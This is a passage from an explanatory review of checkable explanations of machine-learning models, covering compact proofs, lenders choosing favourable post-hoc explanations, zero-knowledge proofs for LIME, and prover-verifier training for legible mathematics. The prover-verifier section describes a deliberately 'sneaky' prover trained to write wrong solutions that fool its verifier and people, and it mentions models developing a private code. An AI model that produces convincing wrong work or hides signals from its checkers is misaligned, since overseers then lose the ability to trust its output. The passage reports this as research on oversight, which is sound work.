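The refinement in the table shows how understanding a model can strengthen a proof about it. Suppose the model's margin for the right answer is the sum of two parts. The first part is 5 in case A and 1 in case B. The second is about 1 in case A and 5 in case B, give or take 0.2. A proof that takes the lowest value of each part separately can guarantee a margin of only 1 + 0.8 = 1.8, even though those two values never occur together. A researcher who knows that the second part depends almost entirely on the case can add its average for each case to the first part before taking the minimum,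 which raises the guarantee to 6 − 0.2 = 5.8.

People can also use a guarantee to grade an explanation. Some of the short proofs replace the model's weighting step with a simplified version. Among proofs of the same type, the guarantee tended to be better for models that the simplified version matched more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a test of both accuracy and simplicity. A proof depends on the explanation, whereas the language models that Poché and colleagues tested could ignore it and solve the task themselves.

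### Why larger models are harder

Gross and colleagues validated the approach on another 604 models with different list lengths, but these were small too. *Evaluating Explanations* names two more papers, from 2024 and 2025, that use the method. Applying the method to a large language model would be much harder, mainly because small errors add up.

If ten layers each multiply a signal by an unknown factor between 0.9 and 1.1, many of these errors would cancel out in practice. But unless we know why they cancel, a proof has to allow for every factor being 1.1, which would make the signal 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times as large. Gross and colleagues ran into this problem even with a single layer. When they approximated its matrices one at a time, the error they had to allow for was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless.

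They suggest that future work could settle for guarantees about typical cases instead of the worst case. This might scale better, but it would give up the certainty that makes a proof attractive. Researchers would also need a formal definition of good behaviour, which exists for a task like naming the largest number but not for an instruction like "do not flatter the user".

### An examiner who distrusts the company

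Even with a guarantee of accuracy, an examiner would need an explanation to learn why a lender refused a particular applicant. The lender may have reasons to prefer one explanation to another.

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish between cooperative and adversarial settings. A developer who is looking for a bug wants the most informative explanation available. A lender that expects a discrimination claim wants one that nobody can contest. It doesn't have to lie, because it can choose among many plausible explanations by varying four things:

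- **The method and its settings.** Four attribution methods gave markedly different answers for the same prediction by the same model. On a set of German credit data, each person had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations.
- **The model.** Two models agreed on 94% of their predictions about diabetes patients, but their SHAP values could differ even where the predictions matched.
- **The model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs.** Many methods test inputs unlike any real person's. The lender can change how the model treats these without changing any real decision.
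- **The comparison data.** As with the two comparison groups in the US rules on refusal notices, a different reference group can change which factor comes first.

Bordt and colleagues found that it can be hard to tell from SHAP values whether a model has learned anything. On breast cancer data, the values for a model with 96% accuracy looked much like those for a model trained on random labels.

Bordt and colleagues then consider an examiner who can run the lender's model on any input. They recommend that the examiner use this access to test the decisions directly, for example by comparing approval rates for men and women, rather than to check the lender's explanations. They argue that even with the source code and training data, an examiner could not identify the correct explanation, because a complicated model has no single correct one.

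This argument works well for an examiner looking for discrimination, but less well for a refused applicant, who usually cannot run the model and may only want to know whether the lender used the right figures. A list of reasons can expose an error in one credit file that testing the model would never reveal.

The lack of a single correct explanation also matters less if the lender has to choose its method in advance. Any reasonable method will do, as long as the lender can't change it when an awkward case comes up. The applicant still needs some way to know that the lender kept to that method.

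### Proving that the lender followed the method

Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, provide a way to check this without revealing the model. The system uses LIME, the method that fits a simple model to the results for similar inputs. It works as follows:

1. The lender publishes a commitment, a short code calculated from the model's weights. The code reveals nothing about the weights, but the lender cannot later find different weights that match it. The lender can commit to LIME's settings too, or simply publish them.
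2. The applicant submits their data and a random number. The lender combines this number with a secret one that it has already committed to, and uses the result to generate the similar inputs. Neither side can therefore pick convenient ones.
3. The lender returns the decision, the explanation and a zero-knowledge proof. This is a cryptographic proof that a statement is true, which reveals nothing else. Here the statement is that the lender calculated the explanation correctly from the committed model.
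4. The applicant's software checks the proof.

Like Lean, the applicant's software can check an answer without repeating the search for it. LIME looks for the weights w that minimise

Σ πᵢ (f(zᵢ) − w·zᵢ)² + ‖w‖₁

where the zᵢ are the similar inputs, f(zᵢ) is the lender's output for each, and πᵢ is larger for inputs closer to the applicant's. The last term keeps the explanation short by pushing small weights to zero. The lender finds w in the ordinary way. It then proves that no other weights could bring the total below a certain value, and that its own total is within a small margin of that value.

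With standard LIME and small neural networks, the lender needed at most about 1.5 minutes to produce a proof, and the applicant's software checked the 13-kilobyte proof in about 0.12 seconds. A variant that first looks for the nearest input with the opposite decision took 4.85 minutes to produce a proof and 0.30 seconds to check it. A mortgage applicant could easily wait that long, but a shop that offers credit at the checkout might find it too slow.

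The models were very small. The neural networks had two layers of 16 units, and the other models combined five or six decision trees. Yadav and colleagues did not test larger networks. They used a server with 64 processors but did not split the work among them, so the work could be done faster.

The proof shows that the lender ran the promised method on the promised model. A lender could still commit to a model it had trained to make biased decisions while LIME gives harmless-looking explanations. Yadav and colleagues point out that stopping this would require a separate proof of how the lender trained the model. The lender could also choose convenient settings before committing to them. If the lender adds data from a credit bureau, the proof can't show that the data are right.

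ExpProof therefore prevents a lender from swapping the model or the explanation from case to case, which is one of the problems Bordt and colleagues describe. It doesn't make LIME faithful. The applicant gets a list of weights to read and a proof that only software can check. An applicant who doesn't understand the weights gains little from knowing they are authentic.

### Training a model to write for a checker

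Few explanations are formal enough to check with Lean or a cryptographic proof. For ordinary prose, the checker can be a language model trained to recognise correct solutions. It will make mistakes, and a stronger model could learn to exploit them.

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems, with correct answers as the only goal. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as judging those from less heavily trained models.

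The researchers then trained two models together. The prover writes solutions, and the verifier, trained with about a thousandth of the computing power, scores how likely each solution is to be correct. Each round has two stages:

1. The verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using examples from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. The prover learns to play two roles. In the "helpful" role it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that do.

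The next verifier trains on the sneaky solutions, so the same trick stops working. In theory, the game ends with a verifier that accepts every solution from the helpful prover (completeness) and rejects every wrong one (soundness). In practice, the prover and verifier only come closer to this result.

Kirchner and colleagues also tested whether people benefited. They gave 75 people up to 45 seconds to judge each solution and collected 15,983 data points. As training went on, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly. By the end, they judged them about as well as the original model's solutions, although the prover now solved many more problems. The prover's own accuracy improved about half as much as it did with training for correct answers alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a "legibility tax".

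Sneaky solutions that fooled the verifier also became harder for people to catch. This result comes from a pilot with only ten people, who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected it.

The sneaky role may keep the text readable. The networks that describe and rebuild activations can develop a private code because both benefit from it. Here, if the helpful prover marked its correct solutions with an odd phrase, the sneaky prover could copy the phrase, and the verifier would have to stop relying on it. In the first round, a very small program could learn to tell the two roles' solutions apart almost perfectly. By the last round it did little better than guessing, so the verifier had to look for actual mistakes. With a different reward, the two roles stayed easy to tell apart and training went worse.

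The verifier's size also mattered. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power was too weak, and the prover wrote repetitive nonsense. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool, and the solutions were again hard to read. The method also needs problems with known answers, and the researchers tested it on only one set of fairly easy problems.

### Later tests

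Ordinary training does not seem to provide the same benefit. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) followed two small language models through their training and had other language models judge their answers. The trained models' accuracy rose by up to 56 percentage points, but the judges became little better at telling right answers from wrong ones. On school mathematics, the judges became worse after a stage of training on preferred answers, mostly because the mistakes were harder to detect.

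Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried to avoid the loss of accuracy by splitting the prover into a solver and a translator. The solver learns only to get the right answer. The translator must rewrite the solution for the verifier without changing the answer. During training, the translator loses reward if it makes the solver's wrong answer look convincing.

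| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the loss in accuracy almost disappeared. The comparison probably exaggerates the advantage over the ordinary game. Kim and Lee note that the game's prover could not reason before writing its solution, which may have lowered its score. Kirchner and colleagues' prover reached about 60%, compared with 80% for the model trained only on correctness.

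Kim and Lee describe the translated solutions as shorter and more structured, but they did not ask people to check them. Shorter solutions are not always easier to check. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that each step of a solution can make sense while the text skips reasoning that only a strong model could fill in. A weak verifier gives some protection against this, but a person may get stuck at a different gap than the verifier would.

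Kim and Lee count a translation as faithful if it ends in the same answer, so a translated solution can also be correct without describing how the solver found that answer. A student checking homework may not mind, but an auditor who wants to know how the solver works would need another source.
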